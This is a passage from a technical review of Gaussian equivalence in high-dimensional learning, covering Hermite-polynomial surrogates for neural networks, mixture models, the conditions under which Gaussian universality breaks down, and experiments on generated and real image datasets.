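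The quadratic term is the first useful one. Take two equally likely clusters with extra variance θ along perpendicular directions γ_1 and γ_2. The average outputs of neuron i in the two clusters differ by

(h_2/2)·θ·[(f_i·γ_1)² − (f_i·γ_2)²].

This is the quadratic shift from the XOR mixture, with θ in place of the squared distance from each centre to the origin. Across p neurons it has length h_2·θ·√p/d. For a ReLU layer with p = d, this is 0.399·θ/√d, which becomes of order one when θ reaches √d. The quadratic term appeared at the same threshold, β = 1/2, when β set the data spread. The threshold also agrees with Cranston and colleagues' theorem on the XOR mixture, where a label-aligned eigenvector can appear once the distance between centres grows like d^(1/4).

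For d = 1000 and θ = √d ≈ 32, the best classifier compares |γ_1·x| with |γ_2·x| and misclassifies about 11% of points. The clusters are therefore quite easy to tell apart, but a tanh network without an intercept still misclassifies 50%.

Separating clusters at +μ and −μ instead requires odd terms, because even terms take the same value at both centres.

### Simulations with two clusters

Demir and Doğan tested the Hermite model on synthetic mixtures with d = n = 1000 and two clusters, using ReLU, tanh and sigmoid activations. In the main experiments, the clusters were equally likely, each had extra variance in one direction, and the label was ReLU(ξ·x). They averaged the results over 20 runs with a ridge penalty of λ = 0.0001 and limited the polynomial to degree 4 for numerical stability.

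The network and the Hermite model had close test errors at every width tested, for all three activations. Their training errors also matched. Both models were simulated with the same trained first layer, so the experiment tests the replacement of the activation, not a theoretical prediction of the error. It also includes ReLU, which does not satisfy the theorem's smoothness assumption.

When the learning rate and data spread contributed equally to β, the error fell as β increased. With β held just below 3/4, the error rose as more of β came from the learning rate. Demir and Doğan conclude that strong structure in the data helps more than a large learning rate. The shift sizes may explain this. At this β, the quadratic term can matter when β comes from the data spread, but with the learning rate alone it would matter only if β were at least 3/4. But changing how β is split also changes the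 input distribution and the scale of ξ, so these results compare different learning problems and don't show that a smaller learning rate is better for a given dataset.

Another set of simulations used ReLU, d = 400 and n = 500, varied β and α together, and aligned ξ with the stretched directions. Beating the linear surrogate generally required a larger β, but for β between 0.4 and 0.7, moving more of the exponent into the data spread was sometimes enough. The size estimates predict this kind of effect for β between 1/2 and 3/4.

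Demir and Doğan also varied the mixture, with p = 1000 neurons and β just below 3/4. When each label identified a cluster, making one cluster more common eventually reduced the error of the ReLU and sigmoid networks to zero, but hardly changed that of the tanh network. Sigmoid equals 1/2 plus an odd function, and this constant term lets a sigmoid network learn to give every input the majority label. Tanh has no constant term, so a tanh network can't produce a nonzero constant score. On zero-mean clusters its score is uncorrelated with the label, so with labels ±1 its mean squared error can't fall below 1, whatever the proportions.

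In a regression task, the error fell as the stretched directions of the two clusters became more aligned. When the directions coincide, the clusters have the same distribution, so the mixture is a single Gaussian. The error also fell when each cluster had more stretched directions. In that experiment, the extra variances were random draws between 0 and d^β, so clusters with more directions also tended to have a larger maximum variance. Demir and Doğan attribute the improvement to this larger maximum, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of directions.

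The stated settings of the balance and alignment experiments are not fully consistent. They list α = 1/2 and extra variances of d^β, but the definition of α requires variances of d^(β/2). Taken literally, the settings would give a combined strength of d^(3β/2), or about d^1.125, which is outside the theorem's range. The network and the Hermite model still agreed closely.

The theorem excludes β = 1, where the shifts no longer shrink and the required degree goes to infinity. Conditional Gaussian equivalence still applies there, but without a finite-degree polynomial. In the simulations, a polynomial of degree at most 4 remained accurate for β close to 1, partly because the series for ReLU becomes inaccurate only at larger shifts. The degree-4 series gives a mean feature of 1.082 at a shift of 1 (the exact value is 1.083), 1.93 at a shift of 2 (exact 2.01), and 2.35 at a shift of 3 (exact 3.00).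 A low-degree model can therefore work well at β near 1 when few neurons have shifts as large as 3, although its error need not vanish as d grows.

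## When does matching means and covariances give the wrong error?

The surrogates described so far need a score that is Gaussian within each cluster, or Gaussian once we fix a few projections of the input. A central limit theorem guarantees this when the score is a sum of many small contributions. But training turns the weights towards directions that help predict the label. If the data or the features are non-Gaussian along such a direction, the score contains one large non-Gaussian term, whose shape affects how often the score falls on the wrong side of zero.

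Matching means and covariances can give an error far from the true one. Suppose two equally likely classes have means ±μ and noise of variance 1 in every direction. The noise along μ is a random sign, +1 or −1, and the noise in all other directions is Gaussian. For class +1, the coordinate of x along μ is then either ‖μ‖ + 1 or ‖μ‖ − 1. If we classify x by the sign of μ·x, the error is 0% when ‖μ‖ = √2, because both values are positive, and 50% when ‖μ‖ = 0.8, because one value is negative. For Gaussian classes with the same means and covariances, the errors would be 7.9% and 21%.

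A classifier that has to learn μ adds some Gaussian noise to this picture. The averaging classifier uses μ plus noise of squared length 1/δ as its weights. For a new input with label +1, its score is ‖μ‖² ± ‖μ‖ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/δ, which gives an error of

½·[ Q((‖μ‖² + ‖μ‖)·√δ) + Q((‖μ‖² − ‖μ‖)·√δ) ].

| Samples per dimension δ (‖μ‖ = √2) | Gaussian prediction | Error with random-sign noise |
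|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 9.1% | 6.0% |
| ∞ | 7.9% | 0% |

The Gaussian prediction is too low at one sample per dimension and too high at four.

### The score as a projection plus noise

Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization*, extend this calculation to general convex losses and smooth penalties. They study linear classifiers and regressions with n proportional to d. Let w̄ be the average of the trained weights over all possible training sets. On a new input x, the score behaves like

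w̄·x + b·z,

where z is a standard Gaussian independent of x and its label. For the averaging classifier, w̄ = μ and b² = 1/δ.

The noise term comes from the difference between the weights from one training set and their average w̄. If this difference behaves like a Gaussian vector with covariance matrix C across training sets, it adds Gaussian noise with variance xᵀCx to the score of a given x. In high dimensions, this variance is nearly the same for every x, so a single number b² describes it. The score is therefore Gaussian in the limit exactly when w̄·x is.

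Researchers use the phrase "Gaussian universality" for several different properties, and Yaakoubi and colleagues separate three of them:

- Performance universality means that errors stay the same when Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance replace the real data.
- Score universality means that the score of a new input is Gaussian.
- Minimiser universality means that the trained weights, viewed as a random vector, are Gaussian.

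The score formula requires only the last property. But Saeed and Montanari's proof of performance universality restricts training to weights that produce Gaussian scores, which excludes weights aligned with a non-Gaussian direction.

Earlier proofs used Gordon's comparison inequality to replace a Gaussian data matrix with two random vectors. No counterpart has been proven for general non-Gaussian data, so Yaakoubi and colleagues conjecture one and derive their equations for w̄ and b from it. They also assume that the resulting optimisation problem has a stable solution.

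Minimiser universality is another assumption. The argument for it is that the optimality condition expresses the weights as an average over many weakly dependent samples, so a central limit theorem should apply. Reportedly, there is no known empirical counterexample when n is proportional to d, and a proof is in preparation.

### Squared loss depends only on second moments

The equation for w̄ explains which losses are sensitive to the shape of the data. With a ridge penalty it reads

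λw̄ = average of c·x,

where c is again the influence of a training sample. For most losses, c is a curved function of the score, so the average of c·x depends on the full distribution of x.

For squared loss, c is proportional to y − w̄·x − b·z. The average then involves only the second moments of x and the average of y·x, and the equation for b involves only the mean squared error. If the test error is also squared, no other property of the data enters. For centred inputs with identity covariance and a linear target w*·x plus noise of variance Δ, the formula of Yaakoubi and colleagues becomes

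test squared error = (Δ + (1 − κ)²·‖w*‖²) / (1 − κ²/δ),

where κ is again the factor by which the penalty shrinks the fitted weights. The same formula holds for Gaussian inputs, even if the scores have a completely different distribution.

Their first experiment changes the loss gradually. The inputs have 30 independent features, each with two peaks in its distribution, and the training set has 50 samples with a linear target. The training loss is (1 − η)·(s − y)² + η·|s − y|, so η moves it from squared to absolute loss. At η = 0, Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance give the right error, although the histogram of the scores is visibly non-Gaussian. For η > 0, the Gaussian data no longer predict the error. (The absolute loss has a kink, so it does not satisfy the smoothness conditions of the theory.)

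With squared loss, a surrogate must also preserve the average of y·x. It does so if the target is linear or if the labels identify clusters whose means the surrogate preserves. But if y is the sign of a projection of x, changing the distribution of that projection changes the average of y·x, as it did when a single Gaussian replaced two clusters.

In the second experiment, a linear classifier separates the handwritten digits 3 and 6 from 4 and 7 in the MNIST dataset. Its scores do not follow a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, and error estimates that assume one are clearly off. Replacing the images with Gaussian data that match their mean and covariance also changes the error substantially. The score density and error computed from w̄·x + b·z closely match the measured ones. Each class contains two digits, so part of the non-Gaussian shape may come from clusters within a class.

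### Classes built from non-Gaussian factors

Mai and Liao have a proven result for a narrower family of data. In their 2025 paper, each input is a sum of d independent factors,

x = Σ_k (y·s_k + e_k)·v_k,

where the v_k are fixed, linearly independent vectors and the e_k are independent noise variables with symmetric distributions and variance 1. A fixed number q of the factors carry a signal s_k > 0 about the label. The others have s_k = 0 and contain only noise. If every e_k is Gaussian, this is the usual mixture of two clusters with means ±μ and a shared covariance.

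The theorem assumes that the informative vectors v_k are orthogonal to the uninformative ones and that the factors have bounded fourth moments. Training uses a ridge penalty and a smooth convex loss such as squared, logistic or squared hinge loss. The proof leaves out one sample at a time, as in their earlier analysis of Gaussian clusters. In the limit, the score of a new input is distributed as

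y·m + σ·z + Σ_{k≤q} ψ_k·e_k,

where z is a standard Gaussian and a system of equations determines m, σ and the ψ_k. This has the form w̄·x + b·z. Yaakoubi and colleagues show that their own equations reduce to those of Mai and Liao for this kind of data, so the conjectural theory agrees with a proven result in at least one non-Gaussian case.

Only the q informative noise variables appear separately in the score. The weights spread over the other d − q variables, whose combined contribution is Gaussian whatever their individual distributions. The mixture surrogate therefore gives the right training and test errors if the informative variables are Gaussian within each class. This is a condition on the data, whereas the mixture equivalence theorem of Dandi and colleagues assumes a central limit theorem for the scores, which cannot be checked from the data distribution alone.

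Mai and Liao state that this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Necessity makes sense for the distribution of the scores, but the misclassification errors alone can still coincide at isolated sample sizes, as they nearly do at δ = 2 in the table above.

The simulations use d = 200, n = 600 and one informative factor with signal √2. When the 199 uninformative factors have uniform noise and the informative one has Gaussian noise, the scores within each class are Gaussian. They are not Gaussian when the informative factor has uniform noise and the other 199 have Gaussian noise. The effect on the error depends on the shape of the informative factor's noise. A classifier that uses only this factor has an error of 9.2% with uniform noise, 7.9% with Gaussian noise and zero with random signs.

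### The right classifier with the wrong error

The error on new data depends on both the trained weights and the distribution of the test inputs. To isolate the effect of the weights, Mai and Liao compare a classifier trained on the real data with one trained on the matching Gaussian mixture, testing both on the same inputs. They prove that the two have the same limiting error on any test set if the informative factors are Gaussian or the training loss is the squared loss; otherwise the classifiers differ.

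With squared loss, the surrogate gives the right weights but can still give the wrong test error, because that error is computed on Gaussian inputs. In a simulation with d = 200, n = 100 and random-sign noise in the informative factor, training with squared loss gave two classifiers whose scores on real test inputs were indistinguishable. With squared hinge loss and n = 600, the scores were very different.

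This insensitivity is a disadvantage when the shape of the noise contains useful information. For example, suppose the covariance is the identity and there are two informative factors, with signals 1.5 and 0.5. The noise is a random sign in the first factor and Gaussian in the second. For class +1, the first factor is either 2.5 or 0.5, so its sign alone always gives the correct label, and any weight on the second factor only adds noise.

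Minimizing squared loss with unlimited data and no penalty still gives weights proportional to the class mean, (1.5, 0.5), because these weights are best for Gaussian noise. For class +1, the score then has mean 4 or 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the error is ½·Q(2) ≈ 1.1%.

Training with logistic loss can instead keep increasing the weight on the first factor, because every sample lies on the correct side by at least 0.5. The relative weight on the second factor and the error then both shrink to zero.

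| Unlimited data, no penalty | Squared loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture with the same means and covariances | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Random-sign noise in the first factor | 1.1% | 0% |

Squared loss is therefore no longer the best choice, although it was for Gaussian clusters. Mai and Liao observed the same reversal with finite data, using n = 800, d = 200 and two informative factors. They tuned the ridge penalty for squared loss. Logistic loss did no better than squared loss on the Gaussian mixture, but it was more accurate after they replaced the Gaussian noise in the first factor with random signs.

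They do not determine which loss is best for a given non-Gaussian mixture. For linear regression with non-Gaussian noise, the best loss depends on the number of samples per dimension, and they ask whether the same is true for these mixtures.

### Clusters with a random scale

In the factor model, most weight vectors still produce Gaussian scores, and trouble arises only when the weights line up with a few directions. A random scale shared by all coordinates makes the score non-Gaussian in every direction. Mai and Liao describe a model of this kind that Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo study in *Classification of heavy-tailed features in high dimensions* (2024). An input with label y is

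x = y·μ + √ω·g,

where g is a standard Gaussian vector and ω is a random variance drawn anew for each input. If ω occasionally takes very large values, the clusters have heavy tails.

The classification error depends on the distribution of ω, even when the average variance is fixed. Suppose ω is 0.1 or 1.9 with equal probability, with average 1, and ‖μ‖ = 1. A classifier given μ has an error of Q(1/√0.1) ≈ 0.1% when ω = 0.1 and Q(1/√1.9) ≈ 23% when ω = 1.9. Its average error is 11.7%, compared with 15.9% for Gaussian clusters of variance 1.

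The formula w̄·x + b·z fails here too. The fluctuating weights contribute a variance xᵀCx that is proportional to ω, so no single b describes it.

The input is Gaussian once ω is fixed, so if ω takes only finitely many values, we can treat each value as a separate cluster and use the mixture surrogate. Heavy tails require infinitely many values. The theorem of Dandi and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes a fixed number of clusters and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's.

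### Gaussian inputs and quadratic features

Gaussian equivalence can fail even when the inputs come from a single isotropic Gaussian. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* shows this for random features when n and p are both of order d². At this scale the network can learn quadratic functions of the input, and a quadratic function of a Gaussian need not be Gaussian.

Its introductory example replaces the random features with all quadratic ones. For each input x, the features are the d numbers (x_i² − 1)/√2 and the products x_i·x_j with i < j. Every weighted sum of these features can be written as

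f(x) = (xᵀBx − tr B)/√2

for a symmetric matrix B, and its variance is the sum of the squared entries of B. In the basis of B's eigenvectors, f becomes a sum of independent terms b_k·(g_k² − 1)/√2, where the b_k are the eigenvalues and the g_k are standard Gaussians.

Suppose f has variance 1. Its average fourth power is then

3 + 12·Σ_k b_k⁴,

compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian. If all d eigenvalues have the same size, the excess is 12/d, and f becomes Gaussian as d grows. If B has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the excess is 12 for every d. What matters is whether the largest eigenvalue vanishes. The paper uses a general theorem of Nualart and Peccati, by which a polynomial of this type, of any fixed degree, becomes Gaussian exactly when its fourth moment approaches 3.

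Now let the target depend on a single projection of the input, y = ((u·x)² − 1)/√2 with ‖u‖ = 1. Its matrix is uuᵀ, which has one non-zero eigenvalue. Ridge regression recovers a fraction a of the true coefficients and adds an error that spreads over many eigenvectors. On a new input, the score behaves like

a·((u·x)² − 1)/√2 + b·g,

where g is an independent standard Gaussian. The first term is a shifted chi-squared variable, the square of a Gaussian, and it does not disappear as d grows. The Gaussian surrogate replaces it with a Gaussian of the same variance.

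For example, suppose n = d²/4, about half the number of features, and let the penalty go to zero. Ridge regression then roughly projects the true coefficient vector onto a random subspace of half the dimension, which gives a = b = 1/2. The test squared error is (1 − a)² + b² = 0.5 for both the real model and the surrogate.

Suppose we instead measure error by how often the score and the target differ in sign. If both are Gaussian, with correlation 1/√2, their signs differ 25% of the time. With the chi-squared term, numerical integration gives 28.7%. The surrogate also gets the balance of signs wrong, since the real target is positive for only 32% of inputs rather than half.

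### Why only the all-squared case survives

The same pattern appears for ReLU random features. In simulations with d = 50, n = 1250 and λ = 0.001, *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* compares two targets made of quadratic and cubic terms. The first uses polynomials of a single projection u·x, while the second spreads coefficients of the same total size at random over all polynomials of degrees 2 and 3. The Gaussian surrogate predicts the same errors for both targets.

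For the random polynomial, the surrogate's predictions were correct for every combination of training and test loss. For the single projection, they were correct for only one combination:

| Training loss | Tested with squared error | Tested with misclassification error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Wrong | Wrong |

The reason is the same as for non-Gaussian classes. Squared training loss uses only second moments, so the surrogate gives the right values of a and b. Squared test error also depends only on a and b, so the top-left entry is correct. Misclassification error also depends on the shape of the score distribution. With hinge loss, each sample's influence is a non-linear function of its score, so the chi-squared shape changes the trained values of a and b. Even the squared error then differs from the prediction.

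Whether matching means and covariances gives the wrong error depends on more than the target's second Hermite coefficient. The paper shows that a correction is needed whenever the target depends on a fixed projection of the input, and that products such as (u·x)·g(x), with g a polynomial, can also require one. A target that depends only on polynomials spread over many directions needs no correction.

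### Keeping a few components exactly

The repair is to leave the important projection untouched and make everything else Gaussian. Write t = u·x for the projection that determines the target. The repaired surrogate replaces the output of neuron i with

h_0 + h_1·(f_i·u)·t + (h_2/2)·(f_i·u)²·(t² − 1) + Gaussian part.

The Gaussian part is independent of t. It contains the linear contribution of all directions other than u, the remaining quadratic contributions with each product replaced by an independent Gaussian, and independent noise for degrees 3 and above. If the target depends on m projections, the surrogate keeps m(m + 1)/2 quadratic polynomials. This number does not grow with d, so methods for Gaussian data can still handle the rest.

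This correction was unnecessary when p was proportional to d because the quadratic term was small. The vector of (f_i·u)² over all neurons has length about √(3p)/d, which for d = 1000 is 0.05 when p = d and 1.7 when p = d². Conditioning also restored the equivalence after a large gradient step, but in that case training had built a shared direction into the first layer, whereas here the first layer stays random and the target selects the direction.

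*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* proves that the repaired surrogate has the same limiting training error as the network and, under further conditions, the same test error. The proof has two stages, each replacing the training samples one at a time. The first stage replaces the terms of degree 3 and above with noise. The second replaces the quadratic terms away from the special projections.

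For the second stage, the learned score must not contain another large chi-squared term. The score's quadratic part corresponds to the matrix Σ_i w_i·f_i f_iᵀ/√p, so the proof must show that this matrix has no large eigenvalue outside the special directions. It removes one direction at a time from both the inputs and the first-layer weights, then compares the original training problem with the reduced one. This resembles leaving out a sample, except that the argument must hold for every direction at once.

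The simulations cover settings that the theorem's assumptions exclude. The activation must be a polynomial, or have Hermite coefficients that decay fast enough, and its linear coefficient h_1 must shrink slowly as d grows. The condition on h_1 is a technical device to control large eigenvalues of the feature covariance. The loss must be smooth and convex, which excludes hinge loss, and the penalty must not vanish too quickly. Squared loss needs only minor changes to the proof.

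The repaired surrogate also predicts when the network can fit all training labels exactly. In simulations of binary classification with d = 50 and n = 0.45d², the labels followed a logistic model of one projection of the input. The repaired surrogate closely predicted the width at which an exact fit became possible, but the Gaussian one did not. For purely random labels, an exact fit is possible once p exceeds n/2, the familiar threshold of two samples per weight. The Gaussian surrogate needs no correction in this case because the labels do not depend on any projection.

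### Mixtures at the quadratic scale

Random features need n and p of order d² to learn the XOR mixture, so an error formula for mixtures would be especially useful at this scale. A Gaussian surrogate with a separate mean and covariance for every cluster is not enough. To see why, suppose the network has learned the best quadratic score, (u·x)² − (v·x)², whose sign is the oracle's rule. For an input from the cluster centred at u, this score is

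(1 + τ·g_1)² − (τ·g_2)²,

where g_1 and g_2 are independent standard Gaussians. It has mean 1 and variance 4τ² + 4τ⁴. For τ² = 0.1, a Gaussian with this mean and variance is negative 6.6% of the time, but the true error is 2.5%. The Gaussian prediction is too high because the first square can never be negative, which makes low scores rarer. At τ = 1 the two errors happen to be almost equal, at 36.2% and 36.5%.

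A natural repair would condition on the cluster and the two projections u·x and v·x, then treat the rest of the features as Gaussian. The theorems in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* do not justify this, because they assume inputs from a single isotropic Gaussian. The paper announces two companion papers, one with explicit error formulas and applications, and one that extends the repair to n and p of order d^k. The theorems of Cranston and colleagues cover the XOR mixture at this scale but do not give a test error.

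Yaakoubi and colleagues suggest a formula that could apply more widely. Suppose that fixing a few variables S makes the classifier's input Gaussian with mean m(S) and covariance Σ(S). The score then behaves like

w̄·m(S) + √(w̄ᵀΣ(S)w̄ + b²)·z.

Both the mean and the variance can change with S, and either change can make the overall score non-Gaussian. For the XOR mixture, S would contain the cluster and the two projections. But the theory assumes that the largest eigenvalue of the covariance stays bounded, whereas the covariance of random features with a fixed non-zero h_1 and p of order d² has about d eigenvalues of order d. Applying the formula at this scale would therefore require a new proof, as well as proofs of the conjectures it already depends on.

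## Do trained networks and real images follow the predictions?

The theorems assume that inputs come from Gaussian clusters, and most also assume that the first layer stays at its random initial values. Experiments with images relax one or both assumptions. Nearly all of them check whether the error of a model trained on images agrees with the error of its surrogate trained on matching data as the number of samples grows.

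A surrogate is only meant to reproduce a network's error curve, and two networks can have identical error curves without having learned the same function. For example, suppose the data form two clusters at ±μ with identity covariance and ‖μ‖ = 1. Two averaging classifiers trained on separate datasets, each with as many samples as dimensions, both have an error of 24%, but they give different labels to about 25% of new inputs. Only a few experiments compare the functions themselves.

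### Why generated images resemble Gaussian mixtures

Many of the experiments use images from a generative adversarial network (GAN) instead of photographs. A GAN passes a vector of independent Gaussian numbers through a chain of layers to produce an image. A conditional GAN also takes the desired class as an input, so it can supply as many labelled images as an experiment needs.

It also makes the images easier to analyse. Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data*, call a random vector x concentrated if every function f with slope at most 1 satisfies

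P( |f(x) − average of f(x)| > t ) ≤ C·exp(−(t/s)^q),

where the constants C, s and q don't depend on the dimension. Standard Gaussian vectors have this property with q = 2, and any Lipschitz map preserves it. Fully connected layers, convolutions, pooling, ReLU and residual connections are all Lipschitz. GAN images are therefore concentrated, and so are the features that another network computes from them. The slopes of successive layers multiply, so the argument also needs a limit on the largest singular value of each weight matrix. The designers of BigGAN, the generator in the experiments, proposed such a limit because training was otherwise unstable.

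The theorem concerns the matrix of inner products between the samples' feature vectors. For concentrated data from a fixed number of classes, the matrix's eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors behave as they would for a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances. Seddik and colleagues tested this on 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers, using features from three standard image networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-201). The eigenvalues and top two eigenvectors matched those of the Gaussian mixture. They also matched for real photographs from the ImageNet dataset, although the theorem does not cover real photographs.

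The paper concludes that these features behave as Gaussian mixtures for linear classifiers, but the theorem doesn't establish that much. A uniform random variable is a Lipschitz function of a Gaussian one, so a cluster with uniform noise along the informative direction is also concentrated. Yet in Mai and Liao's example, such clusters gave a different error from the matching Gaussians. The inner products and labels determine a least-squares fit, but not how often it misclassifies new data.

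Dandi and colleagues discuss a more direct argument, based on a theorem of Bobkov. If x has identity covariance and its length barely fluctuates, then its projections onto most directions are nearly Gaussian. However, the theorem does not identify the exceptional directions, and training may select one of them. Real images may also have too few underlying variables for a central limit theorem to apply. Estimates of this number are about 15 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and about 35 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072 pixel values.

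### Images behind an untrained layer

The closest test of the mixture equivalence theorem keeps the first layer random and changes only the data. Dandi and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST and passed its images through 1,176 random tanh features. The task was to separate odd-numbered from even-numbered classes, so each label covered five clusters. For comparison, they drew data from a mixture of ten Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one class's features.

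Estimating these covariances takes a lot of data, which is a good reason to use a GAN. The estimates use a million generated samples, while the real dataset has 7,000 images per class, or about six per feature. With so few images, the estimated eigenvalues would range from 0.35 to 2.0 even if the true eigenvalues all equaled 1.

Ridge and logistic classifiers were trained with λ = 0.0001 on the images and on the Gaussian mixture. Averaged over ten runs, the training errors on the two kinds of data were extremely close at every sample size, and so were the test errors. The theorem does not guarantee this agreement, because it relies on a central limit theorem that the paper does not prove for a generator with learned weights, and it excludes the squared loss used in ridge regression. Both sets of errors come from simulations, so the experiment tests whether a Gaussian mixture can replace the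 images, not whether a formula predicts the error.

Pesce and colleagues also passed real images through a random layer, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, but they replaced the real labels with ones generated from a random projection of the features plus noise of variance 0.3 or 3. Because these labels have so little connection to the image classes, their theory predicts that a single Gaussian is enough if the clusters share a covariance.

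For ridge regression with a vanishing penalty, the measured training and test errors followed the single-Gaussian formulas on all three datasets as the number of samples varied. Logistic classifiers also followed the curves predicted for them, including the number of samples at which a hyperplane can no longer separate the labels. With larger penalties (λ between 0.1 and 10), a Gaussian with the covariance of the image features predicted the errors for ridge regression on CIFAR-10 and logistic regression on MNIST.

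Pesce and colleagues repeated the ridge regression without the random layer, using raw CIFAR-10 images, wavelet-transformed images, and images after an orthogonal random projection. The training error still followed the formula, but the test error clearly no longer did.

Only the test error is informative about the images, because the projection argument gives the same training error for any data matrix of full rank. Pesce and colleagues suspect that the covariances of the raw images differ too much between clusters. In the earlier least-squares example, unequal covariances also changed only the test error.

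Differences in contrast between images could have the same effect, since an image's contrast acts like a random scale shared by all its pixels. A random layer can remove these differences. Pesce and colleagues used the sign function as one of their activations, and sign(Fx) does not change when x is multiplied by a positive number. Erf and tanh behave nearly the same way when their inputs are large. If this explanation is right, the random layer makes the images more nearly Gaussian by discarding their overall scale.

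### Real labels and trained features

Random labels are an easy test of the single-Gaussian theory. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, also test it with real labels. In their model, each input has two sets of features, one that the label depends on and one that the classifier receives. The surrogate models the two sets jointly as a single Gaussian vector. They prove formulas for this surrogate's training and test errors under general convex losses, and conjecture that the formulas also describe a wide class of real data and feature maps.

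For ridge regression, the formulas need only the covariance of the visible features, their average product with the label, and the mean squared label. A researcher can measure all three on a full dataset and then predict the errors of a model trained on a small part of it. The predicted training and test squared errors are related by

training error = test error / (1 + V)²,

where V solves

V = average over eigenvalues ω of ω / (λ + (n/p)·ω/(1 + V)).

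The average is over the eigenvalues of the feature covariance, and λ multiplies a penalty added to the sum of the losses, not their mean. The labels don't appear in V. When n > p, V approaches 1/(n/p − 1) for every full-rank covariance as the penalty goes to zero. In this limit, the training error at two samples per feature is a quarter of the test error. This ratio matches the earlier training and test errors of Δ/2 and 2Δ for a single Gaussian with a linear target.

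Loureiro and colleagues applied the formulas to classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, with λ = 0.01. They used the raw pixels, random erf features, the kernel that these features approach at infinite width, and a wavelet transform. They report that the measured curves follow the predicted ones, although the features are not Gaussian.

Squared loss removes most of the dependence on the shape of the data, but the formulas also assume that quantities such as xᵀCx are nearly the same for every input x. Images whose lengths vary a lot violate this assumption, which could help explain the failure on raw CIFAR-10. The two experiments also used different datasets, labels and penalties, so they don't show which of these differences matters most. The success on MNIST also doesn't extend to misclassification error, as the MNIST example of Yaakoubi and colleagues showed.

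The surrogate can also describe features that a network has learned. Loureiro and colleagues generated images with a GAN, took both sets of features from networks trained on real data, and fitted only a last layer. Their formulas also matched these learning curves, but they report cases where the Gaussian curves differ from the real ones.

In this experiment, the last layer is fitted after the network has learned its features, so the features are a fixed function of the input. The surrogate requires the covariances of these features, which have to be measured after training, so it predicts how the last layer learns from the features but not how the network learned them. For random layers, the covariances can be calculated in advance, and Schröder and colleagues have proved a Gaussian equivalence for several random layers in a row. There is no comparably general formula for trained layers.

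### One gradient step on clothing images

Demir and Doğan's Fashion-MNIST experiment included a first layer trained for only one gradient step. They used the same type of GAN as Dandi and colleagues and chose two tasks, distinguishing T-shirts from trousers and sandals from ankle boots. They used 500 training samples of 784 pixels each, or about 0.64 samples per dimension.

The images had to be changed considerably to meet the assumptions of the theory. From a million generated samples per class, Demir and Doğan estimated each class's mean and covariance. They then

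1. subtracted the class mean from every image;
2. rescaled one class so that both had the same total variance;
3. multiplied all images by a constant that set the total variance to d, which is 784;
4. added independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 to every pixel.

Half of the total variance in the final data therefore comes from artificial noise. This noise contributes the identity matrix in the assumed covariance, and the images contribute a few directions with much larger variance. A person can still easily tell the two classes apart.

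A Hermite model of degree 4 had nearly the same test error as the network. Three details limit what follows from this result.

The experiment sets the learning rate to 1 and treats the data spread as of order d, which gives β = 1. The polynomial theorem requires β < 1, so the agreement is evidence that the theorem can be extended to this case.

The Hermite coefficients also differ from the theorem's. After preprocessing, tr Σ is 2d, so the theorem's scale would be b = √(d/tr Σ) ≈ 0.71. Demir and Doğan use b = 1, which fits the polynomial to the total variance of a neuron's input. This may work better in practice when the stretched directions contribute half of that variance.

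Finally, the comparison replaces only the activation. The Hermite model keeps the original network's learned first layer and takes the same kind of images as input. A degree-4 polynomial leaves ReLU noise of only 0.07, so the two models could agree even if the images were far from a Gaussian mixture. The experiment by Dandi and colleagues tests the data assumption more strictly because it replaces the images.

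Subtracting the class means also leaves no average class signal along the shared direction v, as is true of all zero-mean clusters. In a second experiment, Demir and Doğan subtracted only the overall mean and reduced λ to 0.00001. The Hermite model again matched the network, and both had lower errors than before.

They also increased the learning rate in the experiment with centred classes. The network's error fell as η approached order d, even though v contained only noise. This may be because the noise is larger along the directions in which the images vary most, which help to tell the two shapes apart. Stronger feature learning helped most on these images at such learning rates, where β is between 1 and 2. Demir and Doğan left the Hermite model out of the plot for this range because the equivalence no longer holds.

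### Training both layers on inputs that are not Gaussian

For small networks, differential equations can describe how both layers change throughout training, as they did for the XOR mixture. *Gaussian Universality in Neural Network Dynamics with Generalized Structured Input Distributions* (Bae and Jeong, 2024) tests how much such equations depend on Gaussian data. Each input x has 1,000 entries and is generated from a hidden 500-entry vector c using a random matrix and a function such as the sign or tanh. A fixed "teacher" network with two hidden neurons computes the label from c, and a "student" network of the same size learns to predict the label from x by stochastic gradient descent.

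The equations assume that c is a standard Gaussian vector. Bae and Jeong replaced it with Gaussian mixtures of 2 to 16 components, each with variance 1 and a centre drawn at random between −α and α. For α up to about 0.1, the mixture is almost a single Gaussian, and the student followed the equations. For α = 1 and α = 10, the student clearly departed from them. But when Bae and Jeong rescaled every entry of c to have mean 0 and variance 1, the student followed the equations even at α = 10. Rescaling also worked for uniform, Laplace, Poisson and Pareto distributions, but not for the Lorentz distribution, because it has no finite mean or variance.

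Bae and Jeong explain the agreement by arguing that the averages of functions such as the sign and ReLU depend mostly on the first two moments of their input. The ordinary central limit theorem offers a simpler explanation. In their derivation, the mixture component of each entry of c is drawn independently. The networks receive weighted sums of 500 such entries, and these sums are nearly Gaussian whenever a single entry has finite variance.

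This means the data have no clusters in the sense used for classification, where the choice of cluster shifts all coordinates together. The labels also come from the teacher and don't indicate which component a sample came from. The experiment shows that the equations still work when the coordinates are non-Gaussian. This is consistent with the failures of the single-Gaussian surrogate on clustered data, which rescaling each coordinate would not fix.

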